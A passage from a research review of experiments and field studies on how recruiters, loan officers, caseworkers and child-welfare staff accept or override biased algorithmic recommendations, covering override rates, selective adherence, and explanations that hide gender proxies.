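Nor did the overrides improve the results. The table compares the applicants whom professionals chose with those whom the aid recommended:

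| Aid | Recruiters: sums by chosen applicant | Recruiters: sums by recommended applicant | Bankers: points repaid by chosen applicant | Bankers: points repaid by recommended applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | – | 109.1 | – |
| Fair | 59.9 | 61.2 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Generic | 59.9 | 64.8 | 109.8 | 119.8 |

Professionals without an aid did no better than chance. Always following the generic aid would have earned a recruiter about 84 cents more on average, and a banker 43 cents. These gains may be overstated, because the researchers had trained the aids on the same applicants. The gains are also small enough that some professionals may not have tried very hard.

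The experiment is a poor test of domain expertise. The recruiters had no special knowledge of who adds quickly, so they had no sound ranking of their own to compare with the aid's. They also had only six facts about each applicant, whereas real recruiters can read a full CV and talk to the applicant.

The study had no comparison group of laypeople. Among the professionals, 44% had more than five years' experience and another 35% had three to five, but the results chapter and the annex of regressions don't compare choices by length of experience. The published results therefore don't show whether veterans responded differently from newcomers. Others could check this with the researchers' published data, which sort experience into four bands.

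### Less discrimination, or discrimination against women?

Professionals without an aid slightly favoured women. Other things being equal, a woman had about a 54% chance of being chosen over a man. Both male and female professionals favoured women, which is surprising because half of the professionals had said they preferred men.

The 2024 paper by Gaudeul and colleagues concludes that the generic aid turned this tilt into discrimination against women. The results chapter of the 2025 report concludes that both aids reduced gender discrimination. Both conclusions can be true. Suppose the generic aid lowered a woman's chance from 54% to 48%. The gap between the sexes would shrink from eight percentage points in women's favour to four in men's. Measured by the size of the gap, discrimination would have fallen, even though the aid had introduced discrimination against women by reversing the gap's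 direction.

The difference in statistical method probably matters less. The 2024 paper used a separate regression for each type of aid. The 2025 report used one regression on all the data but allowed the effects to differ by aid, which should give similar estimates. In both publications, the generic aid moved choices away from women, and the executive summary of the 2025 report keeps the earlier conclusion. In the 2025 results, too, the generic aid pushed male professionals past equality into a bias against women and had a weaker effect on female professionals.

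The generic aid marked women down for being women. This made the result more equal only because the professionals had initially favoured women, so "reduced discrimination" is a misleading description of what the aid did. In an office that already favoured men, the same aid would have widened the gap.

The results for nationality are clearer. The generic aid made professionals less likely to choose Italians, even though the professionals knew it favoured Germans. The fair aid did not discriminate by nationality, but German professionals who used it kept their preference for German applicants.

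### Adding one bias to another

The 2024 paper concludes that professionals showed selective adherence, following the generic aid more often when it shared their preferences. The evidence for this is mixed. The aid moved men more than women towards choosing male applicants, as expected under selective adherence. But the researchers contradict themselves on nationality in the 2025 report, writing in one passage that the generic aid influenced Italian professionals more and in another that it influenced Germans more.

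A better test uses the preferences that each professional stated at the start. In its simplest form, a choice between a man and a woman might work like this:

chance of choosing the woman = 50% + own preference + push from the aid

If the effects of an aid and personal preferences simply add together, the aid pushes everyone by the same amount, and preferences matter equally with or without it. Under selective adherence, the push towards men would be larger for people who already preferred men. Gaudeul and colleagues found that preferences had about the same influence on choices with the fair aid, the generic aid and no aid, which looks more like addition than selective adherence. A female applicant still faces both biases if the recruiter prefers men and the aid favours them.

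The same result bears on the economist Khan's (2023) worry that even a fair aid could make a prejudiced person discriminate more effectively. Suppose a recruiter hires a woman only if she seems better than the man by at least two units of work. The woman would produce seven units and the man six. A perfectly accurate aid reveals a gap of one, so she never gets the job. Without the aid, the recruiter has to estimate the gap. If these estimates vary around the truth with a standard deviation of two units, the gap will look like two or more about 31% of the time, and the recruiter will hire her by mistake.

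The researchers found no sign of this in their experiment, but that is weak evidence against Khan's argument. Khan assumes that people use the aid's information about quality, and the professionals in the experiment hardly used it, since they agreed with the strongest recommendations only 55% of the time.

### Knowing and accepting

After making their choices, the professionals with an aid rated its fairness. Those with the generic aid rated it as fair as those with the fair aid rated theirs. Recruiters' ratings averaged about 3 out of 4, and bankers' about 2.7. Most had said earlier that gender and nationality mattered to them when choosing an applicant. This may explain why they didn't rate the generic aid lower, since someone who believes nationality is relevant to a loan has little reason to call an aid unfair for using it. Some may also have forgotten the warning.

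These ratings are better evidence of attitudes than of behaviour. How much the professionals said they had relied on the aid was unrelated to how often they followed it. When asked whether choosing by gender was acceptable in the experiment, they answered, on average, close to "no, rarely", even though most had given gender some importance.

The researchers also interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment for an hour each. The volunteers compared two applicants while thinking aloud, then saw the aid's grades and commented on them. Before seeing any grades, an Italian banker comparing a German man with an Italian woman reasoned that wages were somewhat better in Germany and that the man might have a better-paid job. Such knowledge makes someone good at lending, but here it makes a preference for Germans look like a careful assessment of risk.

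Others put the employer first. A German banker asked whether to take the applicant's perspective or the bank's, and said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some interviewees would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted their company's strategy, and some gave formal instructions priority over their own doubts. But an Italian HR professional said that non-discrimination was now more or less an obligation in recruitment.

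Interviews with thirteen volunteers can't show how common these attitudes are, and people may act differently at work than they say they would. But the interviews show how a professional can understand a discriminatory recommendation and still accept it, either because it matches a personal preference or because it seems to serve the employer. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, such a person has epistemic access but lacks fitting intentions. More experience in lending would not necessarily help, because loan officers also learn what the bank wants as they gain experience.

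People may also feel less responsible when a recommendation comes from a machine. Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh (2024), cited by Gaudeul and colleagues, found that decision-makers do not necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm. They attribute this to people shifting responsibility for an unethical act to the authority that directed it.

### When nobody discloses the bias

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues found much stronger effects when they did not tell participants about the bias. They analysed the choices of 528 people who screened applicants for 16 occupations, half high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half low-status, such as housekeeper. The participants were US residents recruited through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and were not a sample of recruiters. Asked about their experience of hiring or managing staff, 39.2% said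 they had a small amount, the most common answer.

Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, explains in the trade-press article *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* that privacy concerns make real hiring data almost impossible to obtain. The experiment therefore used invented applicants, all of them men. Their names and their membership of student or cultural associations indicated their race.

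In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five applicants. Two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. In the remaining rounds, participants had chosen either two white applicants and one from the other group, or the reverse. Participants did the first round without recommendations. In later rounds, a simulated AI recommended the two groups equally, favoured one of them moderately, or recommended only members of one. The researchers based the moderate bias on tests of three real language models.

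The estimated chance that a participant chose both white applicants was as follows:

| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| Equal for both groups | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favoured white applicants | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| Only white applicants | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| Only the other group | 9.3% | 13.8% |

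Participants slightly resisted the most extreme recommendations, but when the AI was moderately biased, their choices differed from its recommendations by no more than chance could explain. An AI that recommended only Black, Asian or Hispanic applicants was about as influential as one that recommended only white applicants.

The design made the recommendations easy to accept. The four main applicants were about equally qualified, so someone with no strong opinion could reasonably use the AI to break the tie. Choosing both recommended applicants and the best of the rest was enough to produce a biased result. Participants also had little chance to detect the bias. An even-handed AI that recommended two of the four qualified applicants at random would pick both from the same group one time in three. Each participant saw only one round with extreme bias and one with moderate bias, so a suspicious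 pattern could easily have been due to chance.

The difference between the 90% in this experiment and the 55% among the European professionals doesn't show that either disclosure or professional experience protects people. The Joint Research Centre's professionals also followed the fair aid only 55% of the time, so a warning about discrimination can't be the main reason they followed so little advice. The applicants they assessed differed in education, income and interview scores, which gave the professionals other reasons to choose, whereas Wilson and colleagues had deliberately removed such differences.

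Wilson and colleagues also looked at whether participants' characteristics might explain their choices. Adding experience of hiring or managing to their statistical model did not improve it, and neither did adding familiarity with AI in hiring. This is the closest these experiments come to testing whether experience affects how people respond to discriminatory advice, but the result is exploratory. It is also based on one question with three possible answers, so a shop manager who had hired two assistants could give the same answer as a professional recruiter.

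The effect of people's opinions of the AI depended on whether its recommendations matched stereotypes. When the AI recommended only white applicants for high-status jobs, or only the other group for low-status jobs, people who considered its advice unimportant changed their choices by about 4 percentage points on average. When it went against these stereotypes, their choices changed by about 49 points. Wilson and colleagues think people may find it easier to spot a bias that matches a familiar stereotype. If so, a recruiter who knows the usual patterns of discrimination in a trade could still miss an unusual one that an AI has learned.

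### Taking a bias test first

Some participants took an implicit association test before screening applicants, and others took it afterwards. The test is a timed sorting task that measures how readily someone associates racial groups with high or low status. Many employers already use such tests in training on unconscious bias.

The trade-press article reports that bias fell by 13% when people took the test first, but the underlying result is less clear. Taking the test first raised preference for Black and Hispanic applicants for high-status jobs by about 13 percentage points. In the comparison with Asian applicants, it lowered preference for them for low-status jobs by a similar amount. The overall relationship between task order and job status was statistically significant, but no individual comparison was.

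These figures also average all the rounds, including those with no recommendation or an even-handed one, so taking the test may have made people's choices less stereotypical in general without helping them resist a biased AI. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices, so any effect may have come from the test drawing attention to race and status. The researchers measured choices made within minutes of the test, and a recruiter who took it months earlier might behave no differently from one who never took it.

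### Who notices

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach asked people directly whether they had noticed a bias. In *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024), their study of discrimination between German and Turkish candidates, 260 people chose applicants for two jobs with help from a biased or unbiased hiring algorithm. Participants could edit the algorithm's scores in two rounds of screening and then ask for changes to the final selection.

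About 60% of participants with the biased algorithm failed to notice the bias, even when the researchers asked about it directly. Yet participants with the biased algorithm edited more scores than those with the unbiased one, so some may have corrected unfair scores without recognising the discrimination. Anyone who sees two equally qualified applicants with different scores can raise the lower score without asking why it was low. This helps the applicant, but it won't lead anyone to report the algorithm.

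People who edited more scores were more likely to notice the bias. The researchers conclude that relying less on the algorithm helped people notice, which is plausible because editing scores means comparing qualifications. But people who already suspected discrimination may also have made more changes. In either case, letting people adjust individual scores gives them more opportunity to act on a doubt than asking them to accept or reject a whole recommendation.

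Participants with more negative attitudes towards the group being judged were less likely to notice the bias. A low score for a Turkish applicant looks correct to someone who expects Turkish applicants to be weaker. Prejudice can therefore stop a checker from noticing discrimination, as well as make them more willing to accept it. An employer would struggle to tell from a recruiter's decisions alone whether the recruiter had missed the discrimination or accepted it.

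Knowing about discrimination may help people resist biased recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Jussupow and colleagues in which only evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes in society relied less on a gender-biased AI. This awareness is separate from recruiting expertise, so a new recruiter may have more of it than an experienced one.

### Advice that confirms a belief

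The term "selective adherence" comes from public administration research. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested whether people follow algorithmic advice by default or mainly when it fits a stereotype. According to *Michael is better than Mehmet*, they found no general automation bias, but participants were more likely to rely on an algorithm's negative assessment when it concerned someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

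The pattern did not appear when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants. They ran this version soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to the problem. If they are right, the civil servants' advantage may fade as people forget the scandal. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the scandal from that of professional experience.

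Selective adherence makes an aid's errors harm one group more than another, even when the aid makes those errors equally often for both. Suppose a benefits office uses an aid that wrongly flags 10 in every 100 honest claimants, whatever their background. If officials overrule half of the wrong flags for majority claimants but only a fifth of those for minority claimants, they will investigate 5 in every 100 honest majority claimants and 8 in every 100 honest minority claimants.

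Professionals can also be selective about which recommendations they follow when no ethnic stereotype is involved. According to Gaudeul and colleagues' summary, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found that police officers followed AI recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgement. This is partly what defenders of expertise hope for, since an officer with sound intuition will reject bad advice. But if years of patrolling one neighbourhood have taught an officer to suspect its residents, a recommendation that discriminates against them will seem to confirm that suspicion.

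## Overrides in working organisations

In the experiments on discriminatory advice, participants knew little about the applicants and had little to lose. A call worker at a child-welfare hotline has heard the caller, a loan officer has interviewed the borrower, and both have a caseload and a supervisor. They may correct unfair recommendations more often than the Joint Research Centre's professionals did because they know more, or less often because they have more to lose. Field studies record what such people do at work, although the right answer is seldom known for every case.

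### Reading an override rate

Staff in Polish job centres accepted 99.4% of the profiles that the algorithm gave to job seekers, according to a 2015 report that Delobelle, Scott and colleagues cite in *Time to Question if We Should*. That is an override rate of 0.6%, or 6 in every 1,000 cases. Perhaps the profiles were nearly always right, or perhaps the counsellors hardly checked them. The rate fits both stories, because it mixes three unknown quantities:

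override rate = (share of recommendations that are bad × share of bad ones overridden) + (share that are sound × share of sound ones overridden)

Three imaginary offices with 1,000 recommendations each could all report the Polish rate:

| Office | Bad recommendations | Bad ones overridden | Sound ones overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent aid, excellent checkers | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.6% |
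| Poor aid, checkers who seldom act | 200 | 6 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Poor aid, checkers who override at random | 200 | 1 | 5 | 0.6% |

The override rate limits how many errors counsellors can have corrected. If 10% of the Polish profiles were wrong, counsellors who changed 0.6% of all profiles cannot have corrected more than 6% of the wrong ones. If women made up half of the job seekers, counsellors changed at most 1.2% of women's profiles, so any bias against women carried over into the decisions almost unchanged. But to learn how many profiles were wrong, someone would have to assess a random sample of job seekers, including those whose profiles the counsellor accepted, without seeing the algorithm's answer.

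Delobelle and colleagues cite later research in which counsellors in Poland accepted profiles they knew to be wrong, which suggests that failure to notice errors was not the main problem. The European Data Protection Supervisor described heavy workloads, missing guidelines and hostile managers, which help to explain why counsellors accepted these profiles. The system also recorded every overruled profile, so managers could easily monitor overrides.

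Counsellors may also have seen little to gain from correcting a profile, since this could change which programmes a job seeker was entitled to but not how many places were available. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (2025) that fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received any kind of employment programme in 2011, three years before the algorithm was introduced.

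An average override rate can also hide unequal treatment between offices. The study of Kentucky judges found two sources of the racial gap. Judges overrode low-risk scores more often for Black defendants, and judges in whiter counties followed the scores more often. Suppose judges in a mostly white county release 90% of the defendants a tool rates low-risk, and judges in a more mixed county release 70%. If 80% of white low-risk defendants and 30% of Black ones appear in the first county, and the rest appear in the second, then 86% of the white defendants and 76% of the Black defendants are released. No judge in this example treats defendants differently because of race, so a review of any single judge's overrides would not reveal the gap.

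### A faulty score at a child-welfare hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a tool to help call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. It turns records of a family's contact with child welfare, the courts, public benefits and health services into a score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's predicted risk of removal from home is 18 or more, the screen labels an investigation mandatory, but the worker can still decline one with a supervisor's approval.

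A technical fault then gave some families the wrong score, often because the system returned a zero where the family had a history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to study how workers respond to incorrect scores. They compared the score workers saw with the correct score in 11,802 reports from the tool's first 17 months.

Workers declined to investigate 34% of the cases labelled mandatory and 43% of the cases wrongly given that label. This gives a d′ of about 0.24, or a little more because the 34% includes the wrongly labelled cases, so workers were only weakly able to tell wrong labels from right ones. But some of the wrongly labelled cases may have missed the cut-off by a single point, so a worker who investigated them was not clearly mistaken.

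Workers did much better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest, a d′ of about 0.8. Investigators' later decisions support the workers' judgement. More than half of the investigated families whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

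The workers took some account of the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have earned the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%.

A tool biased against Black families will tend to score them too high, and the workers were worse at catching inflated scores than scores that were too low. Outside the highest band, they did not clearly discount inflated scores. Judges in Maryland showed a different pattern in an earlier study that De-Arteaga and colleagues describe. When clerical mistakes produced the wrong sentencing recommendation, judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh and to go along with ones that were too lenient for violent offences. Staff may be quickest to correct the kind of error they have learned on the job to fear, which at a child-protection hotline is a missed case of abuse.

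### Racial gaps in the same county

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened in Allegheny County if the tool had decided alone. After the county supplied better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in an *Extended Analysis*. These are the shares of reported children whom the county investigated, or would have investigated, in cases where workers had a choice:

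| Who decided | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Workers kept most of the tool's racial gap out of their decisions, but their own gap was almost the same as before. There is therefore stronger evidence that they resisted a new disparity than that they reduced an old one. De-Arteaga and colleagues likewise found that the tool had no significant effect on racial gaps. However, Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, cite two other evaluations of the Allegheny County tool in which racial disparities fell.

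The tool's gap of 17.9 points is larger than the workers' gap of 7.1 partly because the tool alone would have led to more investigations. It would have sent investigators to about 59% of Black and white children combined, while the workers sent them to about 47%. A stricter cut-off that flagged only the mandatory cases would have reduced the tool's gap to 11.7 points. Drawing a straight line between the two cut-offs gives a gap of 15 or 16 points at the workers' rate of investigation. The workers' actual gap was less than half of that estimate.

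These gaps don't directly measure discrimination, because reports about Black and white children may differ in seriousness. Comparing accuracy is one way to allow for that, and the workers again treated the groups more evenly than the tool did. The tool's accuracy differed by 13.6 points between Black and white children, and the workers' by 5.8.

The evidence on overall accuracy is unstable. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. With the better data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate. The measure also favours the tool, because it counts a decision as right if it matches the outcomes the tool predicts, and workers were also trying to judge other things.

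The workers may have reduced discrimination without noticing it. The research group GroupLens (2022) describes one worker who read a family's criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs, and who thought a prison sentence from ten years earlier was irrelevant. Where the police arrest Black people more readily, an old conviction is partly a proxy for race, so a worker who disregards it for ordinary professional reasons also removes the proxy's effect. GroupLens leaves open whether workers reduced the disparities on purpose.

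This is the best field evidence that domain expertise protects people. Knowing which facts matter to a child's safety partly substituted for knowing about discrimination. This protection would fail where the profession itself gives too much weight to the fact tainted by discrimination.

### A randomised trial in child protection

Comparisons with a hypothetical algorithm depend on assumptions about what the algorithm would have done alone. Grimon and Mills instead ran a randomised trial in another American county. For about half of 4,681 reports, chosen at random, teams of about five social workers could consult a score of a child's risk of removal to foster care. They handled the rest as usual. Consulting the score was voluntary, and the teams did so in at least 73% of the decisions for which it was available.

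Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among the children whose teams had the tool, although the teams investigated no more families than before and did not simply investigate more children with high scores. Notes of their discussions suggest that the score saved them from piecing together a family's history, and that they spent more of the discussion on what had recently changed.

The results for fairness are encouraging but less certain. Teams with the tool investigated low-risk Black children less often, at rates close to those for other low-risk children, and Grimon and Mills detected no resulting increase in harm. But only 4% of the children in the trial were Black. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income roughly halved, but the reductions were not statistically significant by the usual standard.

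The teams and the algorithm seem to have corrected each other. The score steered teams away from needless investigations of Black children. Simulations of the algorithm acting alone produced more disproportionate investigation of Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did. An override rate would miss the first effect, because it counts only the times people correct the algorithm.

Team members could also have corrected one another. The tool improved equity more in larger teams, so what looks like an individual worker's skill may partly be the group's. A recruiter who reads applications alone has no colleague who might ask why an old conviction should matter.

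### Swedish caseworkers and the cost of a smaller gap

The Swedish Public Employment Service used an algorithm with 26 inputs to predict who would find work without help. It recommended independent job search for people with good prospects and a support programme for the others. Caseworkers saw the recommendation, met the job seeker remotely and made the decision. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) analysed about 130,000 such decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. Job seekers booked a time slot without knowing whom they would meet, so chance largely determined which caseworker they got.

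One measure of success is the share of people left to search independently who find a job. A high share means that caseworkers correctly identified those who did not need help. Compared with always following the algorithm, caseworkers' decisions lowered this share by 1.3 percentage points, from about 59% to 58%. Only one caseworker in five did better than the algorithm. Caseworkers who departed from it more often also had lower employment among all their job seekers.

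The algorithm they failed to beat classified only 68% of job seekers correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. It lacked good data on individuals, so it relied heavily on postcode statistics, including the local share of foreign citizens. It also used country of birth directly.

It also recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their chances of finding work justified. Caseworkers offset this by sending more Swedish-born people to programmes. This made the allocation more even, which counts as a correction on a measure of group gaps, but employment among the Swedish-born then fell, and employment among immigrants did not change.

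It is not obvious which group the algorithm disadvantaged. If a place on a programme keeps someone from taking a job, the group with fewer places may be better off. Rambjer could follow people for only 12 months, and only in half of the cases, so training that takes longer to help would look like a failure.

Poor judgement probably does not fully explain these results. Caseworkers had to give a reason when they rejected a recommendation for the job-search assistance programme. When they wrote that the person had good prospects of finding work, they were right more often than chance would predict. Rambjer concludes that many departures from the recommendations served aims other than those in the official brief, which would mean they reflected motive more than skill.

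Recorded overrides gave an incomplete picture of caseworkers' disagreement with the algorithm. Caseworkers had to give reasons for only some departures from its recommendations, so a count of the 3,161 reasons on file would miss the rest. They could also correct a job seeker's details and run the algorithm again. If the recommendation changed to the one they wanted, they could accept it, and the file would record agreement.

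### When there is nothing to override

In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) studied 86 caseworkers and 3,183 job seekers in Fribourg, Switzerland, in 2013 and 2014. For a random half of each caseworker's job seekers, the caseworker's screen showed a prediction of how long the person would stay unemployed, with no recommendation attached. The aim was to direct early help to people at risk of long unemployment.

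When the algorithm predicted a short spell of unemployment, caseworkers were more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month, which was the opposite of what the agency wanted. These job seekers left unemployment sooner. People with long predicted spells did not benefit in this way.

Without a prediction, caseworkers did not give more meetings to people whom they themselves expected to find work quickly, which suggests that they do not simply prefer easy cases. Arni and Körtner think the explanation lies with supervisors, who discuss results with caseworkers. If a job seeker is still unemployed after 120 days, the caseworker would have to explain why if the algorithm had predicted 60 days, but not if it had predicted 300. This explanation fits the results, although the researchers inferred it from a model and did not observe any supervisor assigning blame.

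The predictions were also poor, explaining less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own estimates. They still changed how caseworkers spent their time, and no override log would have recorded this. Arni and Körtner compared effort across predicted durations, not across protected groups. But if an algorithm predicted longer unemployment for disabled people, for example, caseworkers who responded in the same way would give them less attention without ever accepting or rejecting a recommendation.

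### Loan officers who add and subtract value

Lenders can measure the financial effect of overrides. At a Chinese company that lends to small businesses, an AI model recommends whether to approve each application, how much to lend, at what interest rate and for how long. A loan officer then interviews the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the decision and writes down the reasons. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024.

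Officers lent more than the AI recommended, for longer and at lower rates. Average profit per loan was 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan on the AI's terms. Yet officers reduced the value of about 43% of the loans, and the worst losses were larger than the best gains. The comparison relies on assumptions about how borrowers would have behaved on different terms.

Officers added more value when their notes contained information that the AI lacked, such as a family's willingness to support the business or the story behind a lawsuit. They added less when they came from the borrower's home town, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were working at the busiest hours. Chen and colleagues also cite a field experiment by Costello and colleagues (2020), in which lenders with more freedom to depart from a machine's recommendation reduced credit risk, especially for private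 clients with no social media accounts, about whom a machine is likely to have the least information.

These findings concern profit. Chinese privacy law prevented the company from keeping data on rejected applicants, so nobody can check from its files whether officers turned down one group unfairly. Useful knowledge and favouritism are also hard to separate in this setting. In their notes, officers counted a recommendation from an acquaintance or an existing client as helpful information, which an applicant from outside those circles cannot supply.

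*The Power of Disagreement*, a separate field experiment on loan applications, examined which overrides help. It varied how much information evaluators had and whether they saw explanations of the algorithm's recommendations. Evaluators and the algorithm together did better than either alone. Evaluators disagreed with the algorithm for many reasons, but their disagreements were most useful when its output seemed inconsistent, for instance when the factors it highlighted did not fit its conclusion.

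Tian Lu, one of the researchers, told ASU News in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that showing evaluators the reasons barely changed how often they disagreed, but made them more likely to disagree when the algorithm was wrong. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity rose. Suppose an algorithm is wrong about 20 of 100 applications, and evaluators override 10 recommendations. If 4 of those 10 were wrong, the final decisions contain 22 errors, two more than the algorithm made alone. If 7 were wrong, they contain 16. With yes-or-no decisions, overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them correct a wrong recommendation.

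Lu also described the results as fairer, by which he meant that evaluators approved qualified applicants whom the algorithm would have refused, without approving many more risky ones. This benefits those applicants, but fairness in this sense concerns the kind of error made, not the gap between groups. If all the additional qualified applicants approved were men, the gap between the sexes would widen.

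Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran an experiment with an Asian microloan company. Evaluators who had both a large amount of information and the algorithm's explanations reduced defaults below the algorithm's own level, and gender gaps shrank. Evaluators who had only one of the two did not improve on the algorithm. Lu and Zhang think the combination made evaluators reconsider facts that they and the machine had overlooked.

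Human discretion can also cause a gender gap. In 2012 and 2013 a Peruvian bank automatically offered loans to small businesses whose owners scored above a threshold on a psychometric test, while loan officers assessed the rest. *Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?* (Arraiz, Bruhn and Ruiz-Ortega, 2026) compared applicants just above and just below the threshold. Below it, where officers decided, women were as likely as men to receive an offer but 18% less likely to take out a loan, and their loans were 61% smaller. Above it, the researchers found no significant difference between the sexes and no sign of more defaults.

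These officers were replacing the test's decision, not checking it, so the result does not show how they would have handled a biased recommendation. It does show that counting only approvals can miss unequal treatment, because women and men were approved alike but received different terms.

### What staff knew and what an override cost

The cases differ in country, task and quality of the aid, so a comparison can only suggest explanations.

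| Setting | What staff knew beyond the aid | Cost of departing from it | Accuracy or efficiency | Group gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County hotline | The call itself, and correct records | Supervisor's approval for the highest scores | Unclear overall; some faulty scores corrected | Much smaller than under the tool alone |
| Polish job centres | Enough to recognise some wrong profiles | A recorded change; a ban in some offices | Almost no profiles changed | Almost no scope to change them |
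| Swedish employment service | A meeting with the job seeker | Committee approval or a written reason for some changes | Worse than the algorithm alone | Smaller, but employment fell among the Swedish-born |
| Chinese small-business lender | A half-hour interview | A written reason | Higher average profit; 43% of loans lost value | No data on rejected applicants |

Extra information helped most where it was independent of the algorithm's mistake. Call workers in Allegheny County could open the database and see the history that the faulty software had turned into a zero. This was a favourable test of checking because the error was in the calculation and the records were sound. If the records themselves are biased, perhaps because neighbours and teachers report Black families more readily, a worker who consults them will find that they support the biased recommendation.

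Swedish caseworkers met the job seekers and still did worse than a mediocre algorithm, so information alone was not enough. They had to weigh who needed help most against who would benefit most, and some apparently followed aims of their own. The advisers at Georgia State University, who also seemed to know things that the records left out, had the simpler aim of getting students through their courses.

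The formal difficulty of overriding a recommendation explains less than one might expect about how often workers do it. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval, yet workers still declined a third of the investigations that the screen labelled mandatory. Polish counsellors had the authority to change a profile themselves and almost never did. Supervisors in Allegheny were evidently willing to approve overrides, while some managers in Poland discouraged or forbade them. Overrides that are easy to make are not necessarily good ones, judging by the 43% of loans that lost value.

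This evidence is weakest on length of experience. Chen and colleagues could not compare the 24 loan officers by experience because their backgrounds were so similar. The call workers in De-Arteaga and colleagues' study had learned to read raw records before the tool existed. The researchers ask whether people hired later, who have always worked with a score, would catch the same errors.

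## Whether explanations, AI literacy and training can replace domain expertise

An employer short of experienced staff could have the software explain its recommendations or phrase them more cautiously. It could also give staff a course on AI, or have them write down their own opinion before they see the software's recommendation. Any of these measures would replace domain expertise if it let newcomers catch as many discriminatory recommendations as experts do, while overturning no more of the sound ones. A measure that only makes newcomers more suspicious would not achieve this, because they would overturn more recommendations of both kinds without getting better at telling them apart.

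### Highlighting the words behind a recommendation

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 laypeople to decide from short online biographies whether each person was a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer for each of 14 biographies. Six of its answers were wrong, and all six followed a gender stereotype. It mistook three female professors for teachers and three male teachers for professors.

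One group saw only the recommendations. A second also saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "research" or "kindergarten", and a third saw highlighted words associated with gender, including pronouns and "husband" but also "dance" and "engineering". The highlighting came from two models trained on different vocabularies. Both made the same recommendations for all 14 biographies, so every group got the same advice.

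In Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people who saw gendered words highlighted were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation than people who saw job-related words highlighted. They overrode right and wrong recommendations alike. Accuracy was 59.5% without highlighting, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The error rates, excluding the two biographies in which the AI went against the stereotype, imply that people without highlighting overrode about half of the wrong recommendations and 31% of the right ones. Their d′, a measure of how well they distinguished wrong recommendations from right ones, was therefore about 0.5, and neither kind of highlighting improved it.

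Without highlighting, participants mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers, but only 22% of the men. Highlighting gendered words reduced this gap from 19 points to about 10, partly because participants made the mistake about more men. They had also become more willing to override the AI when it called a woman a teacher, whether or not she was one.

### How a fair-looking explanation hides a proxy

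Job-related words had the opposite effect. Participants rated the AI's fairness at 3.5 out of 5 when they saw these words and 2.5 when they saw gendered ones, although its recommendations were identical. The gaps between men and women also widened, because participants corrected fewer of the recommendations that wrongly labeled men as professors.

A word can describe a job and still carry information about gender. In one of the biographies, "students" counted towards teacher and "research" towards professor. If women professors mention their students more often than men do, a model that relies on these words will mistake more women than men for teachers, and the highlighted words will look like good evidence. A checker would have to know how professors of each sex tend to describe their work to see the problem. Schoeffer and colleagues also cite research showing that developers can design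 explanations to conceal the use of a protected characteristic.

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested proxies more directly by asking 350 American laypeople to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university instead, which was sometimes a women's college. In each batch of ten applicants, the AI predicted on-time repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men. The researchers measured fairness by the ratio used in the four-fifths rule, which for the AI alone was 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67.

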